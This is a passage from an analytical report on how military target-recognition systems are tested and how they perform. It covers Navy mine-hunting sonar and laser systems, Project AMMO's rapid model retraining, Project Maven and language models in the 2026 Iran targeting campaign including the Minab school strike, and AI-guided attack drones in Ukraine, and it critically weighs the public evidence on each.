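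When a system's detection rate is lower than expected, the commander also underestimates the danger that remains. Suppose a crew finds 14 mines with a system that the planning software assumes will find 90% of them. The commander will estimate that the enemy laid 14 / 0.9 ≈ 15.6 mines, leaving one or two. If the system actually finds 70%, the best estimate is 14 / 0.7 = 20 mines, leaving six. DOT&E warned of this kind of error with ALMDS and suggested the Navy might have to sweep the area afterwards, which would require mechanical sweeping gear that the ship's equipment did not include.

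### What repeat passes cost

While engineers worked on better sensors, the Navy changed its tactics. Crews searched the same area several times, and software compared the results to "prune out" contacts that did not reappear. In the Navy's modelling, this took less time than investigating every contact.

An invented example shows when pruning works. A sonar searches an area containing 10 mines. Each pass takes 10 hours, finds 90% of the mines and produces 200 false contacts. Checking each contact takes half an hour. After a second pass, the crew prunes every contact that appeared only once.

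| Plan | Mines left on the list | False contacts left | Total hours for searching and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 9 | 200 | 115 |
| Two passes, 20% of false contacts reappear | 8.1 | 40 | 44 |
| Two passes, 80% of false contacts reappear | 8.1 | 160 | 104 |

Pruning saves a lot of time if most false contacts come from things that move or vary, such as fish or noise, but little if they come from stationary objects. Either way, it can discard a mine that the sonar missed on one of the passes. The example assumes that misses on the two passes are independent. A less strict rule, such as requiring two sightings in three passes, would lose fewer mines but take longer.

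The Navy's results were similarly mixed. Pruning brought the sonar's false contacts within the limit in some conditions, but in tests in autumn 2014, far more false contacts in the water column remained after the repeat passes than the Navy had predicted. The laser's repeat passes worked in the 2015 trials, when the water was favourable, but they added time for searching and identification. The Navy had assumed the sonar would need only one pass when it predicted how fast a ship could clear an area.

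### Sensor, software or operator

DOT&E's counts of false contacts usually combine the work of the sensor, its software and the sailors who review the recordings. They therefore do not show how many errors a better recognizer would remove. Some other faults are easier to place:

- *Sensor.* The sonar gave the wrong depth for contacts by more than the Navy allowed in all its modes, and the laser's performance fell in poor conditions. Retraining a classifier cannot recover an object that the sensor did not record.
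- *Operators.* In shallow water, sailors often labelled moored mines as objects on the bottom, which made the mines harder to find again. In a 2012 assessment they also had trouble identifying objects on the seabed through murky water.
- *Contact software.* The program that combined contacts from different passes sometimes listed one mine several times. In 2015 the ship made unnecessary attack runs on mines it had already neutralized. In the 2014 tests the program broke down, and sailors had to keep track of contacts by hand.

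The most serious error occurred between detection and neutralization. In 2014 the sonar correctly detected some mines, but the crew, using the Navy's software, failed to pass them on for neutralization. A test of the sonar alone would have counted those detections as successes. The Navy had not yet found the cause of the failure. DOT&E also reported that crews could not complete a realistic mission without help from testers who knew where the targets were.

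Even with a perfect recognizer, the system would have broken down too often to meet its goals. During the 2015 trials, the ship averaged five hours of mine hunting a week with the sonar, less than a tenth of the planned pace. The Navy cancelled RMS in early 2016. According to DOT&E, the Navy concluded that measurements in tests run from shore had given "a false sense" of the craft's maturity.

### In service without a verdict

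The Navy kept the sonar and developed a new version, the AN/AQS-20C, which is towed by an unmanned surface boat and was declared operational in 2023. DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)* reports that some of the operational tests departed from the approved plan, and recommends correcting software failures and testing again. DOT&E planned to put its findings on effectiveness in a classified report, so the public cannot tell whether the new sonar solved the problem of false contacts. The boat can carry only a limited weight of cable, which restricts how deep it can tow the sonar, as a Navy captain explained in Naval News' *Update on the U.S. Navy's Littoral Combat Ship Mine Countermeasures Mission Package*.

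ALMDS went into service without an initial operational test. In June 2016 DOT&E had concluded that the helicopter equipped with it would not be effective in combat, partly because of its limits outside benign conditions. According to DOT&E, the Navy said in September 2016 that it would use fleet exercises to measure how the laser's detection rate varied with water depth and mine spacing. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, in the report for fiscal 2025, still calls the data insufficient to determine whether the ship's mine-hunting equipment is effective. It adds that the Navy does not intend to carry out the missing evaluation.

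In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that these ships, together with other mine-clearing units, met requirements in the Middle East and could replace the older minesweepers there. In Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026), retired minesweeper captains said the replacements were less effective. After more than a decade of testing and use, the independent testers still could not say how well the ALMDS laser worked. This does not mean that ALMDS fails, and the Navy may have had unpublished reasons for its confidence.

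### Project AMMO

The Navy also hunts mines with small unmanned underwater vehicles, whose recognizers are machine-learning models. The testing of one such vehicle, Knifefish, shows how easily test conditions can favour the software. According to Inside Defense, DOT&E found that the Navy had tested Knifefish in areas similar to those where its developers had trained and tuned the classifier. The developers had also used the few types of mine in the test, according to Defense Daily, and the test gave no data on whether Knifefish could tell mines from other objects. The test therefore did not show how well the classifier would work on a new seabed.

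Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) tries to solve the problem of new seabeds by retraining the recognizer whenever conditions change. The Navy runs it with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. In autumn 2022 DIU gave prototype agreements to five companies, which ExecutiveBiz lists as Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Their tools support a cycle that works roughly like this:

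1. An underwater vehicle records sonar and camera images during a mission.
2. Monitoring software tracks how well the current model is doing and flags failures.
3. Engineers retrain the model with the new images, which may show a different seabed or new types of mine.
4. They prepare the new model to run on the vehicle's own computer.
5. They send it back to the vehicles, and the cycle starts again.

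The Navy tried this at an exercise in autumn 2023. According to a statement published by Domino, the participants collected sensor data, trained new models for a wider range of threats and gave the models to the operators.

Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that, according to the Navy and DIU, update time fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. Domino, which sells the software, claims a larger cut in retraining time, from 12 months to six days, in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*. It also says that the time to put models on the vehicles fell from six months to six days. In April 2026, while the United States was trying to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the work. In *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for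 options* (Stone, 2026), Domino's chief operating officer says that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the strait in a week instead of a year.

All these figures come from the project's sponsors or suppliers, and the week for Hormuz is a forecast. They also measure only speed, so they don't show whether a model updated in six days finds more or fewer mines than the old one.

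### Testing a model that keeps changing

Public accounts of AMMO describe how models are monitored in use in much more detail than how they are tested beforehand. Domino mentions "strict accreditation" but does not explain whether that includes testing recognition or only software security. So it is unclear what tests a retrained model must pass before the Navy relies on it, or whether anyone independent of the developers checks it.

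Monitoring cannot replace such a test, because it catches false alarms much better than missed mines. When the model labels a rock as a mine, someone eventually looks at the rock and can correct the label. A missed mine leaves no contact to look at, so the Navy learns of the error only if another search finds the mine or a ship hits it.

Retraining can also teach a model a shortcut. A team preparing for Hormuz could quickly record images of empty seabed there, but might have images of mines only from the Baltic. A model trained on both could learn to treat anything on Hormuz sand as harmless. As in the tank legend, held-out images from the same two collections would not reveal the fault. To expose it, the team would have to place dummy mines on the Hormuz seabed, or at least insert realistic simulated ones into images of it.

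Using a tested model on a new seabed without retraining it isn't a safe alternative, because its test results come from different conditions. If the Navy does retrain the model, those results apply only to the earlier version. DOT&E made a similar point about equipment in 2015, warning that if the Navy changed its mine-hunting system, the existing data might not represent the new one and some tests might need repeating. Repeating a full operational test after every update would remove the benefit of being able to update a model in days.

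Some of the evidence can be renewed quickly. Engineers can run each new model on a fixed, sequestered set of old recordings within hours to check that it still recognizes the mines that earlier versions did. They can estimate its false contacts on the new seabed from one or two surveys, since nearly everything there is harmless. Establishing how well it detects mines takes longer, because finding all of 20 dummy mines shows with 95% confidence only that the model finds at least 86% of such mines in those conditions.

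The Navy could also test the retraining process itself, as AdaptSAPS did in a simple form with radar images in 2003. Testers would hold back recordings from several seabeds with known mines. For each seabed in turn, they would give the AMMO team a week's data, let it retrain the model, and score the result on recordings the team had not seen. The spread of scores would indicate how far to trust the next retrained model before anyone has tested it thoroughly. The Navy would also learn how often retraining makes a model worse, which it needs to know before sending an update to every vehicle in the fleet.

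## Project Maven and the move to deep learning

Five years before Project AMMO began, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find objects in drone video using *deep learning*, which trains neural networks with many layers. By 2026 Maven had grown into the software that US forces used to choose and strike targets in Iran. Maven's early models went to forward bases within months, so the people who needed their output soon saw their faults. Few of them published numbers, and much of the public record comes from interviews, officials' remarks and *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

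### Clouds labelled as school buses

In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* illustrates the scale with a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

Manson told The Wire China that the memo launching Maven in 2017 defined it very narrowly, as a project to bring AI and computer vision to drone video. According to Lawfare's review of Manson's book, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work formally approved the project that April and wanted AI in real use by the end of the year. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who directed the project, enlisted startups and large companies such as Google, and the team met the deadline. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir,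 a data-integration company, became the main contractor.

A detector of this kind learns from video frames in which people have drawn a box around each object and given it a class, such as "person" or "vehicle". Training adjusts the network to make its boxes and classes match these labels. On new video, the detector outputs a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds. It searches whole frames instead of ready-made chips, so it can raise false alarms anywhere in the frame. Testers also score it against boxes that people have drawn in the same way. If the labellers keep overlooking men under trees, the network learns to ignore them and scores better on the test for doing so.

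Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that the team ran the first algorithms alongside operations at forward centres instead of feeding them straight into operations. This is a sensible way to test a recognizer, because the video is real and nothing depends on the output. The results were poor. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, describes algorithms in Somalia in 2017 that labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. The special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, as Ratches had warned crews would do with a recognizer that raised too many false alarms.

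Maven's models improved. With help from one of the project's contractors, the operators found that the software could sometimes detect people and vehicles. *Point, click, destroy* also describes a drone strike that was about to begin when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. Maven found him faster when the team later ran it on the same video.

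That story shows why soldiers might want such a tool, but it is weak evidence that the tool works, because the team chose the clip knowing a person was in it. A detector that labels half the trees as people would also have found the shepherd quickly, but an analyst who had learned to ignore its boxes would have ignored the one around the shepherd too.

### Soldiers and software looking for tanks

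The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats these figures.

A recognizer that is less accurate than a soldier may still be useful because it is faster. Suppose a unit has 1,000 images with one tank in each, and its analysts have time for only 300. At 84% accuracy, they would correctly identify about 252 tanks. Maven could process all 1,000 images and identify about 600 tanks, or fewer than 300 in snow. Bad weather could therefore remove most of the advantage of speed. These figures also leave out false alarms, which were the main difference between people and software in the Army's tests of the 1990s. Maven's lower score in snow is also hard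 to interpret without the soldiers' score on the same images, since people also find a snow-covered tank harder to see.

The drop is consistent with the older record. Manson describes Maven's move from the deserts of the war on terror to the South China Sea, and one limit discussed in her interview with GZERO Media (2026) is that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

The 2024 percentages are probably out of date after two years of model updates, but later public claims are mostly about speed. CSIS quotes an assessment that, in exercises the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023–24, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An unnamed official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. CSIS writes that the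 software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either.

In November 2026 Paul Damchik, an adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place in our ecosystem", but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). His praise deserves some weight because he has seen the classified work and was willing to call part of the technology overpromised, but he gave no error rates.

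Better figures probably exist inside the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the military and took over production of Maven's computer-vision models in 2022. CSIS's account of the program does not explain how the agency tests or accredits a model before release. An accreditation would be useful to a commander if it listed the terrain, seasons and viewing angles in the test images, because the commander could then check whether the model had been tested on images of snow, for example.

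### A missile finder used at a new angle

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognizer. Defense One first reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software first worked with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The developers then switched to a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the software "was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried that it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

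Confidence scores like these can be more harmful than the errors themselves. An operator who receives 100 reports marked 90% would expect about 90 to be right, but only 25 would be. Raising the confidence threshold helps only if the wrong reports have lower scores than the right ones. AdaptSAPS was designed to penalize inaccurate confidence scores. Its measure of probability error, *E*, would be 0.65 for a recognizer that always stated 0.90 and was right 25% of the time.

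Simpson's remark is good evidence that such a failure happened, because he had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing result. It is much weaker evidence of the failure's size or cause. At least three things changed at once: the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles. The change in angle may well have caused most of the drop in accuracy, since accuracy also fell steeply with viewing angle in Shaya's radar tests, but Simpson's test did not isolate its effect.

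"Accurate" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software missed three in four missiles, or that three in four of its reports were false. Defense One doesn't name the program or give the number of images. If the software was right in 2 cases out of 8, its true accuracy could be from about 3% to 65%, compared with roughly 21% to 30% if it was right in 100 out of 400.

Retellings have already begun to alter the story, as they did with the tank legend. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* quotes the original Defense One article accurately, but HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changes the missile to a surface-to-air missile, perhaps because the article later mentions such missiles as hard to photograph. Livingstone writes that the software scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson described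 only a test with data from a second sensor. The original article also does not connect the software with Maven.

Defense One also quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, on why the military is prone to this fault. A driverless-car company that lacks pictures from some angle can send out a car to collect them. The military may have huge amounts of overhead imagery but very little from any other angle, because nobody needed it before.

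### From a detector to a targeting platform

The name Maven now covers two things that require different tests. One is the set of computer-vision models that detect objects. The other is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that displays those detections together with many other kinds of intelligence. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, CSIS explains, a user works through these steps in one program:

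1. The user selects an object that a model has marked with a yellow box.
2. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of distance, time and fuel.
3. The user chooses one and orders the strike.
4. The user watches the result through the same data feeds.

People used to copy this information by hand between eight or nine systems. The copying must have caused mistakes, so ending it is a gain. But ending it also removed some of the occasions when a second person looked at the target.

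Large language models came later. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. A former technology chief of Maven at NGA told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and plan a response. Users can also upload documents and ask a model about them.

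A detector's errors can carry over into the output of a language model that works from its detections. Suppose the detector raises 300 false alarms for every 18 real vehicles, as in the opening example of rare targets. If a language model is asked to find convoys in that list, most of the entries will be things like trees and rocks, and some of those will happen to lie in a line along a road. The model may then write a fluent summary describing a convoy that does not exist. Testing the detector and the language model separately would not show how often this happens, so testers would have to score the final summary against ground truth.

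The choice of model is also changing. In early 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of Claude, because it wanted to keep its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Evidence about how well Claude did these tasks would not carry over to a replacement. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of release, which leaves testers little time to gather new evidence.

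### Target counts in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With the help of the Maven Smart System, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the platform existed. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through the platform to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets, and that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Manson's book gives 5,000 targets in a single day, which is what 1,000 would become if language models increased it fivefold.

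None of these numbers measures how accurately a system recognizes targets. A target on the list may be a launcher that a detector found in that morning's video, or a naval base that analysts entered in a database years earlier. The public counts do not separate the two, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 1,000 targets depended on a recognizer. The counts also cover what US forces hit, without showing how many of those objects were what the military believed them to be.

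Striking 1,000 targets in a day means one every 86 seconds. The average review could have taken longer, because many people work in parallel and planners had prepared some targets long before, but review time is still limited. If a cell of 20 people, like the one in the Army exercise, each worked a 12-hour shift to check 1,000 targets in a day, they would have about 14 person-minutes per target. Central Command certainly had more staff than that.

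The military says that speed improves judgment. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, disagrees. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate, and that a design flaw in software that handles so much of the work can have outsized effects. He also thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with military success. By July, according to Axios's sources, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar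 point about time to Congress in September, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

Feldstein's argument about time is plausible, but he gives no error rates for fast or slow targeting, and a slower process can also rely on a bad record.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed there and at an adjacent pharmacy, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

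President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. US forces were striking a Revolutionary Guard base next to the school, and the school building had once been part of the base. People briefed on the inquiry said that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also thought the likely cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

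This fault differs from those of the recognizers in Somalia. A detector that labeled the coordinates "building" would have been right. The error was in a record of who used the building. Improving Maven's score on tanks in snow would not have prevented the strike. A test could also easily have missed the error. If testers had scored the target list against the agency's own database, the school would have counted as a correctly identified military site.

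The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site was a school, but the people choosing targets never saw the note because the databases were not connected. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

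Later reporting makes that defence harder to accept. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the reviewers had a reason to look again, even though the warnings concerned the age of the data and did not mention a school. The two accounts are compatible. The record was wrong because of failures that went back years, and people then decided not to check it.

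There is little evidence that AI caused the strike. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target, contrary to many early reports. Central Command declined to discuss the role of AI with the Post. O'Connor lists "an over-reliance on AI" among the causes given in media reports. That phrase could mean that a model's output misled somebody, or only that the software sped up the work so much that nobody stopped to check. CNN's account offers some support for the second reading. Establishing the first would require a record of what the software displayed for that target, and none of these reports provides one.

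The military's full findings might settle the matter, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. Egypt Independent reports that investigators submitted them to Central Command in April. An official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that involved many layers, which is a reasonable explanation for some delay but less so for seven months. Another official told the Associated Press, in an account published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the site of the school. Airwars notes that, as of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

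In September a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's conclusion that the school was the intended point of impact. This fits the outdated-record explanation, since an accurate missile hits whatever is at the coordinates it receives. The conclusion does not show that anyone knew the building was a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Even a mistaken strike is not necessarily excusable, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was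 itself a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might well have worked at Minab, because public information showed the school.

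The new check is also a kind of recognizer, with its own missed detections and false alarms. Testers could measure both on a list of sites whose history they know, including bases that became schools and schools that closed. They would also need to measure how much work the check creates. If the software flagged 300 of 1,000 targets in a day and each review took 20 minutes, analysts would need 100 hours to review that day's flags. Officials who had already ignored one set of warnings to save time might ignore these too.

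Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing practice. He thinks it matters more whether someone checks the results after a strike than whether a person or a machine made the decision. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them.

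## Target-recognizing drones in Ukraine

Maven's detections appear on a screen in a command post, where people can check them before a strike. Attack drones in Ukraine carry the recognition software on board. Jamming often cuts the link to the operator shortly before impact, and after that nobody can correct the drone's course.

### Who picks the target

The most common attack drones are small quadcopters called first-person-view (FPV) drones, because the operator steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that drown out radio signals within 200–300 metres, so the operator tends to lose control on the final approach. *Terminal guidance* software takes over before that. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes a module from the Ukrainian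 company The Fourth Law, which costs $50–100 and works like this:

1. The pilot finds a target in the video and flips a switch, and the software draws a box around the target.
2. One algorithm follows the target as it moves, while a neural network keeps correcting the edges of the box.
3. Another algorithm flies the drone towards the target, even if the radio link fails.

This software can track a tank without being able to recognize one. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), such drones store an image of the chosen target but cannot tell targets apart by themselves. The operator therefore has to recognize the target before the software tracks it.

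Other drones carry software that does recognize targets. The software on the US-developed Hornet, which has a range of 30–200 km, detects objects and labels them on the operator's screen, and the operator decides which to attack, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. The table shows what public sources document for late 2026.

| Function | Who picks the target | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
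| Terminal guidance | The operator, from the video | Both sides use it |
| On-screen recognition | The operator, from the software's suggestions | Ukraine uses it on the Hornet and other drones |
| Search of an assigned area | The software, under rules set before launch | Ukraine's defence ministry lists it as a common use of its models, but gives no numbers |
| Search and attack with no human approval | The software | One developer's unconfirmed claim |

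Official statements leave the third row unclear. *Smart weapons*, a September 2026 statement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and that a human operator makes the final decision. But another ministry statement, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, describes drones that enter an area, detect a target autonomously and "act in accordance with the mission logic". The two statements are consistent only if the mission logic includes asking the operator for a final decision.

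The claim in the last row comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He says ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications in about mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Ukraine has not confirmed this, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (April 2026), which drew on more than a dozen interviews, concluded that no weapon yet did everything from navigation to strike without a pilot. One Ukrainian developer it interviewed disagreed, saying both sides had the capability but did not use it widely. A researcher on Russia told the same outlet that operators still choose the targets for Russian drones.

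News reports of "autonomous" drones often concern only navigation, and a drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not have to recognize anything. In September 2026 a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that Ukraine was striking targets inside Russia with autonomously guided drones, but Janes reports that most of these drones follow pre-programmed routes.

### Combat video as training data

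Thousands of drones film the front every day, giving Ukraine a huge supply of recent images of enemy equipment in real conditions, which earlier developers of recognizers lacked. The defence ministry's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, the army's battle-management system. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. A separate collection, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on aerial targets and includes thermal images taken in different weather and at different times of day. By June 2026 more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to it, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

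In March 2026 Ukraine's government set the rules for companies that want to use Avengers Labs. In August Britain became the first foreign partner (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Up to 12 British companies may train models on the platform, but the data must stay inside it (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). The American company Enabled Intelligence has its own collection of 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*).

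Developers use such data to keep up with the enemy. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small data sets, because these run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. Zvook, a network of microphones, recognizes drones and missiles by sound. According to CSIS, when a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough examples, and then updates all its stations remotely. As with the Navy's mine recognizers, each update makes earlier test results less relevant.

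The 5 million frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov (RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI*). If there were 50,000 flights, each supplied 100 frames on average, and many of those would be nearly identical. A random split could put near-identical frames in both the training and test sets, which could hide shortcuts like the one in the tank legend. It would be better to split by date, for example by training on frames up to March and testing on frames from April. That would also measure how fast a model goes out of date. In its announcements, the ministry does not say how developers split the data or whether the government sequesters any.

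The ministry's main accuracy figure is that software trained on these frames detects 70% of enemy targets. One statement applies the 70% to "all enemy targets" and another to enemy equipment visible in the video, which is an easier standard. In either case, as with Maven, a target that the labellers overlooked would not count as a miss. The figure also describes software that analyses video streams in Delta, and a smaller version running on a drone's chip may do worse.

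The ministry gives no false alarm rate. The system processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, so one false alarm per stream would mean more than 3,000 a day.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most widely quoted estimate, from CSIS, is that terminal guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS's interviewees in several military organizations and companies agreed on these figures, but they did not count sorties for the study, and some of the companies sell guidance software. Kirichenko (2025) reports a rise from 30–50% to about 80%. Using the midpoint of each range, guidance makes a strike five times as likely to succeed by CSIS's figures and twice as likely by Kirichenko's. The two sources may describe different pilots, since CSIS also reports that highly skilled operators reach 30–50% without guidance.

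Both accounts support the view that guidance helps a lot, which makes sense because it deals directly with jamming. But neither reports the weather, the type of target or how many drones hit a decoy. Small Wars Journal (2026) also calls the data on FPV drones too fragmentary for firm conclusions.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by the ministry in September 2026, describes a trial of drones from seven companies. The drones had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six teams passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

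This was a useful check that the products work at all. It was too small to show how well they work. If a product hits with probability *p*, its chance of passing is

3*p*² − 2*p*³,

so a product that hits only half the time passes half the time. Even three hits out of three show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above 37%. The published scenario also has a single target and no decoys, civilian vehicles or jamming. It tested whether the software could follow a vehicle, and not whether it could choose the right one.

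The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold during 2026. It gives no starting number, and the increase could come entirely from using ten times as many guided drones.

The HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, is the best-documented case of a gap between test results and front-line results. UNITED24 Media relays press reports of a secret German trial, and its article *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* gives figures from Axios for an American exercise. Militarnyi's *WELT* reports the front-line result, which comes from a Ukrainian document that the newspaper WELT described. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate in each case.

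| Place | Hits | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Munster training area, Germany | 17 of 17 | 80–100% |
| Pabradė training area, Lithuania | 15 of 17 | 64–99% |
| Front line in Ukraine | 5 of 14 | 13–65% |

The difference between the drones' performance on test ranges and at the front is very unlikely to be due to chance. WELT listed unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls as causes, and reported that Russian air defences were mostly not to blame.

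But the front-line result does not show how well Helsing's recognizer works. According to a German defence ministry presentation seen by Bloomberg, the drones lacked the AI components needed for terminal guidance and visual target acquisition (Kyiv Post). The presentation also stated that only 25% of the HX-2s in one front-line test launched. Helsing disputes much of this. It denies a high failure rate at take-off, calls the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, 2026), and says that the unit that tested the drone asked for more than 1,000 others (Helsing, 2026).

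The hit rate also depends heavily on whether it is calculated from all the drones or only those that took off. If the two front-line figures applied to the same batch, and WELT's 14 cases included only drones that took off, then the hit rate was 36% among those drones but only 9% across the whole batch.

There is even less evidence on recognition than on tracking. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press in April 2026 that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. He spoke anonymously and gave no numbers, but he had no product to sell. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, told the same outlet that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In the demonstration, this was the confidence score that the software displayed above each vehicle. The US Air Force learned from its missile finder that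 such a score is not an accuracy rate.

### The case for combat as a test

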